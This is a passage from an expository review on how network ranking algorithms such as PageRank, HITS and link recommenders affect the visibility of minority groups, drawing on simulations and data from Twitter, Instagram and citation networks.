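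The direction of the bias was nearly the same at every cut-off. A minority that was underrepresented in the top 5% was typically still underrepresented in the top 80%, so a longer shortlist would not have brought it to parity. Preferential attachment without homophily concentrated PageRank among a few people but did not favor either group. In almost every setting, the minority was overrepresented if its members created more ties than majority members did, and underrepresented if they created fewer.

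Espín-Noboa and colleagues write that PageRank can "reduce, replicate and amplify" a minority's representation relative to its share of the population. They did not compare PageRank with a ranking by degree, so their results show when a PageRank ranking is unequal, but not how much of the inequality was already in the ties.

### Twitter's Who-to-Follow

The same simulations covered Who-to-Follow, which gives each user a separate list of suggestions. The algorithm first runs a random walk that always restarts at the user, and the people it visits most become the user's "circle of trust". It then uses SALSA, a relative of HITS, to rank the people whom the circle is connected to and the user does not yet follow, and suggests the highest-ranked ones. To get a single ranking, Espín-Noboa and colleagues counted how often each person appeared in users' top ten suggestions.

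Who-to-Follow favoured the same groups as PageRank in broadly the same conditions, and the majority's homophily was again the best predictor, with 51% of the importance. But fair outcomes were rarer than with PageRank, and scores were more unequal. The counting rule is probably one reason, since someone in eleventh place on every user's list would score zero, while someone in tenth place on every list would get the maximum.

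Espín-Noboa and colleagues then fitted several versions of their growth model to four real networks: citations among physics papers, retweets, links among political blogs, and links among the Wikipedia pages of US politicians. They checked which version came closest to the real rankings in each network. For PageRank, preferential attachment alone did best on the citations and retweets, and preferential attachment with homophily did best on the blogs and Wikipedia. For Who-to-Follow, the version with both did best on all four.

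Homophily was unnecessary to explain the citations, even though papers in both subfields cited almost nothing but their own (the estimates of *h* were 0.94 and 0.96). When both groups are almost completely homophilous, each grows nearly on its own and gets close to its proportional share, which is also what preferential attachment alone predicts. These networks are weak evidence about disadvantaged people because most of the nodes are documents, and the minority in the retweet network consists of users who post hateful tweets.

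### The extreme top of a PageRank ranking

In the growth model, degree follows a power law with a different exponent in each group, so a homophilous minority's share shrinks towards the top of the ranking. Antunes, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute network models, stochastic approximation, and network sampling and ranking algorithms*, proved that PageRank in directed networks of this kind also follows a power law, but with the same exponent for every group.

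This is because PageRank counts indirect followers as well as direct ones, while in-degree counts only direct followers. A minority member gains direct followers more slowly than a majority member does. But unless homophily is complete, some of those followers belong to the majority and attract followers at the majority's faster rate. The chains of followers behind any long-standing member soon contain both groups, and in the long run these chains grow at the same rate for members of either group.

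Stoica and colleagues call PageRank "provably fair" at the top based on this theorem, but the theorem doesn't prove that much. Equal exponents stop the minority's share from shrinking towards zero as the threshold rises, but they don't make it proportional. A member of the majority could still be, say, three times as likely as a member of the minority to score above any given high threshold. Antunes and colleagues also show that the average PageRank still depends on the group, as in the 10.4% example. They do find a practical use for the result in some directed networks, where sampling people by PageRank turns up members of a rare minority but sampling at random or by degree does not.

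The exponents are no longer equal when ties have no direction. *Power-law hypothesis and (un)fairness of PageRank on undirected multi-type PAMs* (Borgs, Henning and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the undirected version of the growth model by showing that PageRank lies between two multiples of degree.

The upper limit comes from an earlier theorem. To see why it holds, we can scale the scores to average 1 and start everyone at 1. Nobody's score is then higher than their number of ties, so nobody passes more than one unit along any tie. A person with *d* ties receives at most 0.85*d* + 0.15, which is no more than *d*. The same holds after every later update.

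Borgs and colleagues derive the lower limit from the fact that many of a very popular person's ties come from recent arrivals, who still have few ties. Each newcomer has at least the score that restarts provide and divides their score among only a few people. A very popular person's PageRank is therefore at least a fixed fraction of their degree, apart from exceptions that become negligible as degree rises.

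PageRank in the undirected model thus has the same exponents as degree, and these exponents can differ by group. For a 20% minority and *h* = 0.8, the fraction of people with a PageRank above *x* falls roughly as $x^{-2.6}$ in the minority and $x^{-1.9}$ in the majority. Each time *x* doubles, the number of minority members above it per majority member falls by almost 40%. Borgs and colleagues also conjecture that a minority's total PageRank is below its population share under homophily and above it under heterophily, at least when restarts are frequent. Their numerical results agree with the conjecture, but they have not proved it.

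Citation networks are close to the directed model, because papers mostly cite earlier papers, and friendship networks are close to the undirected one. Follower networks are somewhere in between, since established users also follow newcomers and one another, so we can't tell from either theorem what PageRank does at the top of the ranking in follower networks.

### PageRank shares in four real networks

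In *Fairness-Aware PageRank* (2021), Tsioutsiouliklis, Pitoura and colleagues measured how much PageRank each group received in four networks, then designed fairer versions of the score.

| Network | Nodes | Group | Share of nodes | Share of PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books on US politics, linked by co-purchases | 92 | Left-wing | 47% | 46% |
| US political blogs, linked by hyperlinks | 1,222 | Left-wing | 48% | 33% |
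| Computer scientists, linked by co-authorship | 13,015 | Women | 17% | 16% |
| Twitter users, linked by political retweets | 18,470 | Left-wing | 61% | 57% |

The blogs stand out because the left receives only a third of the PageRank even though the two sides are almost equal in number. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues attribute this to unequal homophily. They found that left-wing blogs linked to right-wing ones at 28% of the rate expected by chance, while right-wing blogs linked to left-wing ones at only 4%. Putting these rates into the equation for *s* gives the left about 30% of the PageRank, close to the measured 33%.

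However, Espín-Noboa and colleagues counted the links in what appears to be the same collection of blogs and found that about 9% of each side's links go to the other. With those rates, the equation gives the left about half of the PageRank. The two counts are hard to reconcile, so the cause of the gap is less certain than its size.

Women's share of PageRank in the co-authorship network is nearly proportional to their numbers. This fits the network's weak homophily, since men and women worked together almost as often as chance would predict. But the highest-ranked woman came 22nd. In a random ranking of a population that is 17% women, the chance that the top 21 would all be men is about 2%. A group can therefore have a nearly proportional share of total PageRank and still be missing from the top results.

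An overall balance can also hide segregation. The left-wing and right-wing books split the total PageRank almost in proportion to their numbers. But when Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues ran walks that always restarted at one book, left-wing books received 80% to 100% of the score, not counting the restarts, for most left-wing starting books and less than 20% for most right-wing ones. A recommender that used such walks would mostly show readers books from their own side.

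### Why HITS favours the larger group

HITS can disadvantage a minority much more than degree or PageRank does. Stoica and colleagues simulated networks of 1,000 people, 30% of them in the minority, in which each person followed six others. They used the growth model from the glass ceiling theorem and set its homophily parameter ρ to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, which correspond to *h* ≈ 0.91, 0.77 and 0.67.

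At *h* ≈ 0.91, the minority held less than 20% of the places in the top 10% of the HITS ranking, and in every smaller group at the top. Degree and PageRank were fairer. At the two lower levels of homophily, HITS and degree gave similar rankings, and the minority was almost absent near the top of both. PageRank resembled degree for most of the ranking but gave the minority a larger share of the very top places. Very strong homophily therefore brings the minority closer to its share of the top places by degree but pushes it further down under HITS.

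Suppose a majority member and a minority member have ten followers each. In the first round of HITS, every hub score is 1, so both get an authority score of 10. In the second round, each follower's hub score is the sum of the in-degrees of everyone they follow, and a person's authority score is the sum of their followers' hub scores. People therefore score higher when their followers also follow popular people.

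Each of the ten followers follows five other people, so there are 50 back-and-forth paths to other people. Stoica and colleagues derive formulas for where these paths lead. At *h* ≈ 0.91, about 90% of the majority member's paths reach a majority member, but only 28% of the minority member's paths do. Followers mostly belong to the same group as the person they follow, and most of the other people they follow belong to that group too.

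Suppose the majority members at the end of these paths have 40 followers on average, and the minority members have 15. The majority member has 45 paths to the majority and 5 to the minority, which contribute 1,875 to their score. The minority member has 14 paths to the majority and 36 to the minority, which contribute 1,100. Each also gets 100 from the ten paths that lead back to themselves, so the majority member's second-round score is 1,975 and the minority member's is 1,200, although both have the same number of followers.

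The averages of 40 and 15 are invented, but a gap in that direction is realistic. A follow picked at random is likely to lead to somebody popular, and most of the most-followed people are in the majority. As the network grows, the average in-degree of the people reached this way keeps rising in the majority but levels off in the minority.

Later rounds repeat the process on scores that are already unequal. Someone who follows several majority stars becomes a strong hub, which raises the scores of everyone else they follow, most of whom are also in the majority. Nothing in HITS dampens this effect. A hub gives its full score to each person it points to, whereas a PageRank node splits its score among them. PageRank's walks also go only forwards, and the restarts make long paths count for less.

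When a minority member and a majority member have equal numbers of followers, these formulas give the minority member about 89% of the majority member's authority score at *h* ≈ 0.67, 71% at 0.77 and 31% at 0.91. This fits the simulations, in which HITS stayed close to degree until homophily was very strong. The derivation replaces many random quantities with their averages, so the percentages are approximate.

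Researchers already knew that HITS can give the top ranks to one dense cluster when a network splits into disconnected pieces, which they called the "tightly knit community effect". Stoica and colleagues show that the minority is also disadvantaged in networks where many ties cross between the groups, and that this disadvantage grows steadily with homophily.

### HITS on real data, with and without restarts

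Stoica and colleagues also ranked the nodes of three real networks. In a network of 1,281 physics papers, citations between the two subfields were 12% as common as they would be if group membership made no difference. Between men and women, the figure was 44% for likes and comments among about 540,000 Instagram users, and 74% for citations among 1.2 million computer scientists. The smaller subfield in physics and the women in computer science held less than their proportional share of the top places by degree. Men were the minority on Instagram, at 45.6% of users, and held more than their share.

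HITS widened the lead of whichever group was already ahead by degree. The effect was strongest in physics, the most homophilous network, and weakest in computer science, the least homophilous. Three networks are too few to establish a trend, but the order matches the theory. On Instagram the minority gained, so HITS is better described as magnifying an existing lead than as penalising small groups.

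PageRank did less well than the theory had suggested. In physics and on Instagram, it was close to proportional for most of the ranking, but some of the bias returned at the very top, where the simulations had shown an improvement. In computer science, it reproduced the degree gap. Stoica and colleagues suspect that unequal out-degrees are responsible. Everyone in the simulations follows the same number of people, but real authors differ greatly in how many others they cite, and PageRank divides by that number.

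They then tried two variants of HITS. The first combines several of the network's clusters instead of relying on the dominant one. It helped the minority in some networks and hurt it in others. The second, randomised HITS, splits each person's score among their ties and adds a 15% chance of a restart.

On a connected network, splitting scores equally among ties, without restarts, turns HITS back into a ranking by in-degree. If each person's authority score equals their in-degree, they pass one unit back to each follower. Each follower's hub score then equals the number of people they follow, so they pass one unit forward along each tie, and the authority scores don't change. Restarts alter this by giving everyone some hub score regardless of whom they follow, so a tie is worth more if it comes from someone with few outgoing ties.

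In the simulations everyone has the same number of outgoing ties, and randomised HITS gave roughly the same ranking as degree. It did better on the real data, where women were 22% of the computer scientists and made up about 16% of the top 10% by degree, but 21% under randomised HITS. This may be because women receive more of their citations from authors who cite few people, though Stoica and colleagues do not report checking this. It cannot be the whole explanation, because PageRank also gives more weight to such citations and still produced the same gap as degree. Randomised HITS also divides popular people's authority among all their followers, which limits how much popular people can raise one another's rank.

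## How suggestions of whom to connect with feed back into rankings

On many platforms, some of the ties that determine a ranking come from the platform's own suggestions. Features such as Facebook's People You May Know and Twitter's Who-to-Follow use the existing network to suggest connections to each user. Users accept some suggestions, and the new ties affect both the next ranking and the next suggestions. *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that such suggestions produce over half of all links on some networks.

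Most systems that suggest connections recommend friends of friends. If one group already has fewer ties than the other, these suggestions can widen the gap, but under some conditions they narrow it or favour the smaller group.

### One round on a small network

Suppose that six majority members, A to F, and three minority members, X, Y and Z, each follow two people. Among the people a user doesn't already follow, the system suggests the one followed by the most of that user's contacts. Ties go to whoever has more followers.

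| Person | Follows | Followers | Suggestion | Followers if everyone accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | 4 | D | 7 |
| B | A, D | 5 | C (level with E) | 8 |
| C | A, B | 1 | D | 2 |
| D | B, E | 1 | A | 3 |
| E | A, F | 1 | B | 1 |
| F | B, X | 1 | A | 1 |
| X | A, Y | 3 | B | 3 |
| Y | X, Z | 1 | B | 1 |
| Z | X, B | 1 | A | 1 |

For example, D follows B and E, who both follow A, so the system suggests A to D. The system suggests X to nobody, although X has the third-highest number of followers. It can suggest X only to people who follow one of X's followers (F, Y and Z), and each of these three has only one follower, whereas B, who follows A, has five.

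All nine suggestions are to follow someone in the majority. If everyone accepts, the minority's share of follows drops from 28% to 19%, and D ties with X for third place. The process can't continue for long in a network this small, since everyone now follows B. On a large platform, even the most popular people can still gain millions of followers.

The same thing happens on a larger scale in the growth model from the earlier sections. A random friend-of-friend suggestion is the end point of a two-step walk. With a 20% minority and *h* = 0.8, the minority therefore gets 9.4% of suggestions, compared with 12.4% of existing follows. If users accept suggested accounts from the other group a quarter as often as those from their own, about 6.6% of the resulting follows go to the minority. New follows from the recommender are thus more unequal than existing ones, even though it has no information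 about groups.

### The gender gap on Instagram

Ana-Andreea Stoica, Christopher Riederer and Augustin Chaintreau examined this effect in *Algorithmic Glass Ceiling in Social Networks* (2018), using likes and comments among about 550,000 Instagram users, 54% of them women. According to The Morning Paper's detailed summary of the study, *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks* (2018), the data come from 2014 and 2015, before Instagram began suggesting accounts. This gave the researchers a network that Instagram's suggestions had not shaped, but they had to calculate what a recommender would have suggested.

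*Inequality in graph algorithms* (Stoica, 2020) compares two methods of suggesting whom to connect with. The Adamic-Adar index scores a pair of people by the contacts they share, giving less weight to contacts who have many ties. The other method takes a random walk of two steps. Women's share of users already fell as the number of ties rose, and the paper reports that it fell more sharply as the number of suggestions rose.

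In the figures from *How Social Networking Sites May Discriminate Against Women*, a Columbia University press release (Martineau, 2018), women appear to make up 48% of users with at least ten ties, 36% of those whom Adamic-Adar would suggest at least ten times, and 30% of those whom the random walk would suggest that often. The release describes these figures as percentages of women, but the figures for men and women in the original network add up to 100%, so they are probably shares of all users above the cut-off.

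The direction of the effect is clearer than its size. These numbers probably overstate it, because ten suggestions is a much higher bar than ten ties. Martineau reports that it took 320 ties to be in the top 0.1% by ties, but only 23 suggestions under Adamic-Adar and 12 under the random walk to be in the top 0.1% by suggestions. A fair comparison would use the same top percentage of each ranking. In the top 0.1% by suggestions, women's share appears to have been 26% and 28% under the two methods. The release puts their share of the top 0.1% by ties at 54%, which is hard to reconcile with the decline that the researchers describe.

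Stoica, Riederer and Chaintreau also proved that recommendations can widen a gap in a growing network. They used Avin and colleagues' growth model, but let newcomers sometimes choose at random instead of by degree. When the model includes a recommender, existing members also take two-step walks and form ties with the people they reach. They are as likely as newcomers to turn down someone from the other group.

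In both versions, the fraction of people with exactly *k* ties falls roughly as $k^{-\gamma}$, so a higher γ means fewer stars. Stoica (2023), in *Diagnosing Algorithmic Inequality in Social Networks*, gives the result as

$$\gamma_{\text{min}}^{\text{rec}} > \gamma_{\text{min}} > 3 > \gamma_{\text{maj}} > \gamma_{\text{maj}}^{\text{rec}}$$

An exponent of 3 corresponds to a growth exponent of 0.5, which a group has when its share of ties is proportional to its size. The recommender raises the minority's exponent further above 3 and lowers the majority's further below it, so the minority's share shrinks faster towards the top of the ranking.

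The theorem requires a minority group, partial homophily, and equal homophily in both groups. Instagram does not meet the last condition. Men were the minority there but held most of the top places, whereas the theorem would put women ahead. The researchers attribute this to men being more homophilous. Martineau reports that men were 1.2 times as likely to engage with men's photos as with women's, while women were 1.1 times as likely to engage with women's. Stoica notes that unequal homophily can reverse which group gains. The recommender extends an existing lead, whichever group has it.

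### What happened when Twitter introduced suggestions

Twitter introduced its Who-to-Follow suggestions over about a week, starting on 30 July 2010. Su, Sharma and Goel (2016), in *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*, compared the four weeks before with the four weeks after. New follows rose from 7.7 million to 9.5 million a day. Users with up to 10,000 followers gained new followers about 15% faster, and those with more than 100,000 gained them about 50% faster.

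Su and colleagues proved that a friend-of-friend recommender suggests people almost exactly in proportion to their number of followers, if ties are random apart from how many people each person follows and is followed by. In Twitter data from 2015, the most popular users were suggested less often per follower than others, probably because Twitter had adjusted the algorithm to favour variety.

Popular users gained more because their followings had been growing more slowly. Before the launch, accounts with over a million followers grew about 0.1% a day, while those with a few hundred grew about 0.3%. If suggestions add 0.05 percentage points to everyone's daily growth, the biggest accounts grow 50% faster and the smaller ones only 17% faster. Users were also more than three times as likely as average to accept suggestions of the most popular accounts.

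The biggest accounts grew more with Who-to-Follow than they would have without it, but they still had the lowest percentage growth after its launch. The share of new follows going to users with 10,000 followers or fewer fell only from 75% to 71%.

Su and colleagues did not look at gender, race or any other group. If few of the most popular users belong to a minority, an extra boost for popular users will mostly benefit the majority, but that is an inference from their results. The comparison also covers a short period, so some of the extra follows might have happened later anyway. The researchers doubt that anyone could accurately estimate the long-term effect.

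### When a minority gains from suggestions

Fabbri, Bonchi and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Homophily on Disparate Visibility of Minorities*, simulated a single round of suggestions on real networks with groups based on gender or age, and then on artificial networks in which they could vary homophily and group size. Recommenders could raise or lower a minority's visibility, depending largely on how homophilous each group was.

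*Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems* (Fabbri, Croci and colleagues, 2021), by some of the same researchers, simulated 20 rounds of suggestions. The starting data covered 500,000 users of Tuenti, a Spanish social network, and about 2.8 million ties, each recording that one user had posted on another's wall. The researchers altered group labels and ties to create networks with different group sizes and levels of homophily. In each round, a random fifth of users each received three suggestions and accepted one on average. The study measured the minority's exposure as its share of all suggestions.

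The minority received more than its population share of suggestions under all four recommenders when it was homophilous, even if the majority was homophilous too. It received less than its share when it was heterophilous. The disparity was largest with SALSA, the algorithm behind Who-to-Follow, and with collaborative filtering, which infers whom a user might follow from the choices of similar users. It was much smaller with Adamic-Adar and with random friends of friends. Under collaborative filtering the minority's share rose quickly and then levelled off, but under SALSA it was still rising after 20 rounds.

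This seems to contradict the theorem, but "homophilous" means something different here. Fabbri and colleagues measure a group's homophily as the fraction of its ties that stay within the group, minus the group's share of the population. If both groups create ties at the same rate, the minority receives more than its share of ties whenever

$$s_{\text{min}}\,h_{\text{min}} > s_{\text{maj}}\,h_{\text{maj}}$$

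where *s* is a group's share of the population and *h* is its homophily by this measure. All three of the altered networks with a homophilous minority meet this condition, so the minority in each probably started with a lead.

The table shows the results of the two-step calculation for these networks, the growth model and an invented case in which both groups are heterophilous. The calculation uses averages and assumes that everyone creates the same number of ties.

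| Network | Minority's share of people | Share of ties received | Share of two-step suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth model, *h* = 0.8 | 20% | 12% | 9% |
| Small homophilous minority, neutral majority | 10% | 14% | 16% |
| Large homophilous minority, neutral majority | 45% | 68% | 79% |
| Both groups keep 90% of their ties | 30% | 34% | 37% |
| Heterophilous minority, neutral majority | 30% | 23% | 24% |
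| Both groups send 80% of their ties across | 30% | 62% | 43% |

In the first four rows, the group with an advantage in ties has a larger advantage in suggestions. The heterophilous minority in the fifth row stays below its population share, as it did in the simulations. But its exposure in the simulations also declined slightly from round to round, which this simple calculation doesn't explain.

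The minority's share of exposure could grow without most of its members gaining exposure. Fabbri and colleagues found that inequality in follower numbers grew within both groups in every network, and fastest under SALSA and collaborative filtering. In the network with a 10% homophilous minority, the minority did well by group totals, but its most-followed 1% had over 75% of the group's exposure after five rounds. In the network with a heterophilous minority, the system was suggesting only the top 3% of majority members after 15 rounds.

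### Different algorithms, different outcomes

Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues (2022), in *Link recommendations*, tested five recommenders on artificial directed networks of 1,000 people, 30% of them in the minority. They varied both groups' homophily over its whole range and ran each recommender for 30 rounds. In every round, each person followed the top suggestion and dropped one existing follow at random. The researchers compared the minority's share of the top 10% by PageRank before and after the 30 rounds.

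Three of the recommenders were based on short walks: Who-to-Follow, friends of friends, and a PageRank whose walks always restart at the user. They left the minority's share unchanged in most networks and usually lowered it in the rest. With *h* = 0.8 in both groups, they strengthened ties towards the majority and pushed the minority down, as the theorem predicts. When the minority's homophily was 0.9 and the majority's 0.7, they could raise the minority's share.

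The minority lost the most under these three methods when both groups were heterophilous, which is where it usually starts with more than its share of top places. In that case, majority members mostly follow minority members, who mostly follow the majority, so a majority member's friends of friends are mainly other majority members. In the last row of the table, a minority with 62% of the ties receives only 43% of the suggestions. Friend-of-friend systems therefore extend an existing lead when people mostly follow their own group, but they can undo a lead that comes from people following the other group.

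The fourth recommender suggested people who follow the same accounts as the user and produced the largest changes in both directions. The fifth, node2vec, represents people as points in space, with those who have similar surroundings in the network close together, and suggests the nearest ones. Its effects on the minority were smaller and more balanced, and it was the only one of the five that made follower numbers more equal. But when both groups had *h* = 0.8, these two recommenders gradually increased the share of minority members' ties that stayed within the minority, so node2vec could make follower numbers more equal while also increasing segregation.

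### Why the simulations disagree

The studies vary in what they measure. Fabbri and colleagues count suggestions, whether or not users accept them, while Ferrara and colleagues look at who ends up in the top 10%. These two measures can move in opposite directions, particularly if a minority's extra suggestions all go to a few members who were already at the top. In some of Ferrara and colleagues' networks, minority members came to follow one another more, yet the group lost places in the top 10%.

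The effect of suggestions also depends on which ones people accept. In the theorem's model, people often turn down suggested connections to the other group. Fabbri and colleagues tried several rules for which suggestion a user accepts, all of which ignored group membership, and found that the choice of rule made little difference. Ferrara and colleagues cite this finding to justify having everyone accept the top suggestion, but the finding does not show that a preference for one's own group would be harmless. The two-step example suggests that it would do harm, since such a preference cut the minority's share of new follows from 9.4% to 6.6%.

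Replacing old ties changes the network much faster than only adding new ones. Someone who starts with 30 follows and replaces one at random in each of 30 rounds will lose about 60% of the original 30. In the Tuenti simulations, people started with an average of between five and six ties, gained about four more and lost none, so the original pattern of ties had more influence on the result.

Direction matters because a new follow raises only one person's in-degree, while a new friendship gives both people a tie. Abebe, Immorlica and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation*, studied friend-of-friend ties in undirected block models in which people have no bias about which of them to form. They proved that adding such a tie makes a large network less segregated if and only if the network is homophilous. This is because people already have ties to many similar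 people, so the friends of friends they don't yet know are more mixed. It also raises the minority's average eigenvector centrality relative to the majority's. (This score, a relative of PageRank, makes each person's importance proportional to the sum of their contacts' scores.)

However, reducing segregation does not necessarily give the minority more top places. In the earlier block model of 1,000 people, with a 20% minority and tie probabilities of 0.05 within groups and 0.01 between them, 8.6% of ties cross between the groups. Random friend-of-friend ties would reduce segregation, because about 11% of them would cross. Yet the minority has 9.7% of all tie ends and would receive only 7.2% of the new ones, because majority members have more contacts, who also have more contacts. The minority's rank by degree would therefore tend to fall. The gain in eigenvector centrality is small in a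 sparse network, since Abebe and colleagues' proof implies that it comes entirely from leaving out pairs who already have a tie.

The choice of comparison can also reverse a conclusion. Adding a friend-of-friend tie makes a homophilous block model less segregated than before, but Abebe and colleagues show that adding a tie between two random people would reduce segregation more. Zhang, Lu and colleagues compared simulated networks with and without a recommender while newcomers kept arriving, which neither Fabbri and colleagues nor Ferrara and colleagues included. Friend-of-friend suggestions at first made the number of ties per person more equal than without them. After the suggestions stopped, it became more unequal, because early members had gained extra ties that later arrivals never had the chance to form.

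Zhang, Lu and colleagues also simulated a homophilous minority of 40% alongside a heterophilous majority. A recommender that matched people by similarity favoured the minority, as in the Tuenti results. Friend-of-friend suggestions favoured the majority. Majority users were already directly connected to many of the minority members with whom they shared a contact, so the system had mostly majority members left to suggest.

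### Evidence from live platforms

Most of the evidence about minorities comes from simulation. The Instagram study used real ties but hypothetical suggestions, and the Tuenti study simulated both the suggestions and the users' responses. The Twitter study observed a real recommender but did not compare demographic groups.

On SocialBlue, IBM's internal social network, Elizabeth Daly, Werner Geyer and David Millen gave groups of about 600 employees suggestions from different algorithms. Su and colleagues report that the friend-of-friend algorithm gave popular employees disproportionate gains, and Zhang, Lu and colleagues report that the recommenders reduced homophily. On LinkedIn, suggesting more distant contacts helped people pass on job opportunities. *Recommendation systems on social networks* (Su, 2018) describes a randomised experiment with Who-to-Follow that greatly changed individual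 users' networks.

Even a randomised experiment can mismeasure the effect of suggestions, because users who get suggestions form ties with users who don't. If a platform turned suggestions on for half of its users, the other half's follower numbers would change too. Zhang, Lu and colleagues simulated such experiments and applied a correction for this interference. Their estimates of the effect on homophily were still too high for similarity-based suggestions and too low for friend-of-friend suggestions, and in most cases the estimates got worse over time.

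In *Enhancing Structural Minority Visibility in Link Recommendations*, Potka, Li and colleagues used real networks to simulate recommenders designed for fairness or diversity. Some left minority visibility unchanged, while others raised it far above the minority's share. They defined the minority as the members of the smallest tightly connected communities, so their results may not carry over to gender or ethnicity. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) simulates feeds of posts instead of suggestions of people. Feeds may also affect rankings of people, since users are unlikely to follow someone whose posts they never see.

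## What real networks show, and rival explanations

In real rankings, smaller groups tend to rise where ties cross between groups and fall where ties stay within groups, as the growth model predicts. Showing that homophily is the reason is harder, since a group can also lead because its members arrived earlier or produce more, or because everyone prefers them. Ties missing from the data may also partly explain some shortfalls.

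### Four networks, from dating to physics

Karimi and colleagues compared their model with four networks, treating all ties as undirected. They counted the ties inside each group and estimated the values of *h* that would produce those counts. They used a separate *h* for each group because a single figure can hide opposite tendencies. If a 20% minority has *h* = 0.1 and the majority has *h* = 0.7, a standard measure of mixing is near zero, which would normally suggest that neither group has a preference.

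| Network | Size | Smaller group | Estimated *h* (smaller group, larger group) | Its share of the top 10%, from the equations | Its place in the real ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual contacts, Brazil | 16,730 people | Sex workers, 40% | 0, 0 | 63% | Above its share |
| Online dating | 29,341 people | One of two groups of users, 44% | 0.2, 0.17 | 57% | Above its share |
| Co-authorship, computer science | 280,200 people | Women, 22% | 0.57, 0.56 | 18% | Slightly below its share |
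| Citations, physics | 1,853 papers | Classical statistical mechanics, 37% | 0.8, 1.0 | 21% | Far below its share |

The fifth column contains predictions, calculated from the growth equations using the estimated values of *h*. Karimi and colleagues also simulated networks with these values, and most of the real shares fell within the simulations' normal range of variation.

In the sexual-contact network, the smaller group's lead is partly arithmetic. An earlier version of the study, *Visibility of minorities in social networks* (Karimi, Génois and colleagues, 2017), puts the number of ties at 39,044. Each one joins a sex worker to a buyer, so the 6,624 sex workers average 5.9 ties and the 10,106 buyers average 3.9. (The earlier version has the two labels the other way round, but the smaller group comes out ahead either way.)

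Women's share of the top ranks in computer science was close to their share of the whole network, as expected with such weak homophily, although according to the equations they would make up only about 15% of the top 1%.

The largest shortfall was for papers on classical statistical mechanics, which fell far behind papers on quantum statistical mechanics. Physicists presumably cite within their own subfield because those papers are relevant to their work. The gap could still hurt people if a hiring committee compared citation counts across subfields, but it is not evidence about women or ethnic minorities.

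It is also unclear how much of that shortfall homophily explains. With *h* at 0.8 and 1.0, the smaller subfield sends many of its citations to the larger one and gets almost none back. With the nearly equal values that Espín-Noboa and colleagues estimated for physics citations, the equations would give the smaller subfield about 35% of the top 10%, nearly proportional to its size.

Anything that keeps ties inside a group would raise these estimates of *h*, including shared topics, shared workplaces and deliberate avoidance of the other group. A good fit shows that the observed pattern of ties, combined with preferential attachment, can produce the observed ranking, but not why people formed those ties.

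### Visibility on Twitter and Instagram

In *Twitter's Glass Ceiling* (2016), Nilizadeh, Groggel and colleagues sampled 94,645 accounts that were active in February 2015. They identified almost equal numbers of men and women, so group size can't explain a gap between them. The median woman had 200 followers and the median man 163. Among the most-followed quarter of accounts, however, men had 2.24 times as many followers as women, after controlling for account age, number of tweets, number of accounts followed, topics of expertise and whether Twitter had verified the account.

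In the other three quarters, men had between 1% and 7% fewer followers than women. That gap had to be small, because accounts within each of these quarters have fairly similar follower counts. The top quarter includes accounts with up to 42 million followers, so a few celebrities can strongly affect its averages. Men and women were about equally common in every quarter. The study therefore shows that the most popular men had more followers than the most popular women, but not that women were missing from the top quarter.

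Nilizadeh and colleagues suggest that famous people may have brought an existing inequality with them to Twitter. The result also depends on the measure. Men in the top quarter got 16% more retweets than women, but women appeared on more of the lists users make to keep track of accounts.

Instagram shows a similar contrast between the average and the top. *On Influencing the Influential* (Teng, Chen and colleagues, 2020) examined likes and comments from January 2015 to May 2016. Men and women each received 5.16 likes on average, but the top 3.2% of men received more than the top 3.2% of women. Women received 23% more comments than men on average and stayed ahead at almost every rank. But women's comments came from fewer people, and the top men had slightly more different commenters than the top women. Ranking people by comments and ranking them by number of commenters could therefore favour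 different genders.

As in the earlier Instagram studies, women were the larger group, at 52% of users, so minority status does not explain why they lost places. The data are also limited because the collection started from the followers of Instagram's founder and kept at most five reactions per post, which understates the attention the most popular posts received. In a smaller Facebook dataset of 1,870 students, Teng and colleagues found that women received more likes, comments and tags than men at every rank.

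### Averages and top places in citations

*Emergence of Structural Inequalities in Scientific Citation Networks* compares groups of authors in six research fields. For each group, it divides the number of citations members receive by the number they give. It then divides the women's figure by the men's, so a result below 1 means that women receive less recognition than men relative to what they give. The result was below 1 in all six fields. It was closest to 1 in psychology but still below it, even though half of the authors there were women, so being outnumbered can't be the only cause.

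Authors at the world's top 100 universities were an even smaller group, 9% to 23% of authors depending on the field, and their figure was above 1 in all of them. Narrowing the elite to the top ten universities almost doubled its advantage in management, economics and computer science.

These figures cover whole groups, so they don't show who holds the top places. Kong, Martin-Gutierrez and Karimi (2021), in *First-mover advantage explains gender disparities in physics citations*, examined the top ranks of papers that the American Physical Society published between 1893 and 2010. Papers with a woman as first author made up a smaller share of the top 40% by citations than of all papers, and the shortfall grew towards the top. The shortfall was larger when papers were ranked by PageRank.

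### Arrival time

Men entered physics in large numbers long before women did, and early arrivals have had longer to collect citations. This alone can produce the pattern that the growth model attributes to homophily. Suppose people have no preference between groups, but women's share of newcomers rises steadily from 5% to 35%, making women 20% of the field overall. Under preferential attachment, chance aside, the earliest arrivals have the most ties. The top 10% is then the first tenth to arrive, and women make up 6.5% of it and about 5% of the top 1%. These shares are not far from the 10% and 5% that the growth model gives a 20% minority at *h* = 0.8, so it is hard to tell the two explanations apart from a single ranking.

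Comparing people who arrived at the same time can distinguish the effect of arrival time from that of homophily. If arrival time explains the whole gap between the groups, the gap disappears within each cohort. If homophily contributes, the gap remains and widens as the cohort ages, because the two groups gain ties at different rates.

Kong and colleagues similarly compared pairs of papers, one led by a man and one by a woman, whose reference lists overlapped more than chance would produce. The men's papers had significantly more citations in five of ten subfields, but the difference was not significant in any subfield when both papers in a pair had to be published within three years of each other. Publishing first also helped men and women about equally. Kong and colleagues conclude that men's early arrival explains the gap, and that it is "not an intentional act of discrimination towards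 women".

Arrival time evidently matters a great deal, but the evidence does not show that it explains the whole gap. Even with the three-year limit, the average difference favoured men in nine of the ten subfields. Combining the ten test results gives an overall difference that chance would produce only about 3% of the time. That calculation is rough, because it treats the subfields as independent and one paper can appear in several pairs. Kong and colleagues also found that pairs from before 1995 favoured men significantly more than later pairs did. Publication dates cannot easily explain that, because the papers in each pair were at most three years apart, but the men may have had longer careers and been better known by then. Matching the authors' career stages as well would test this.

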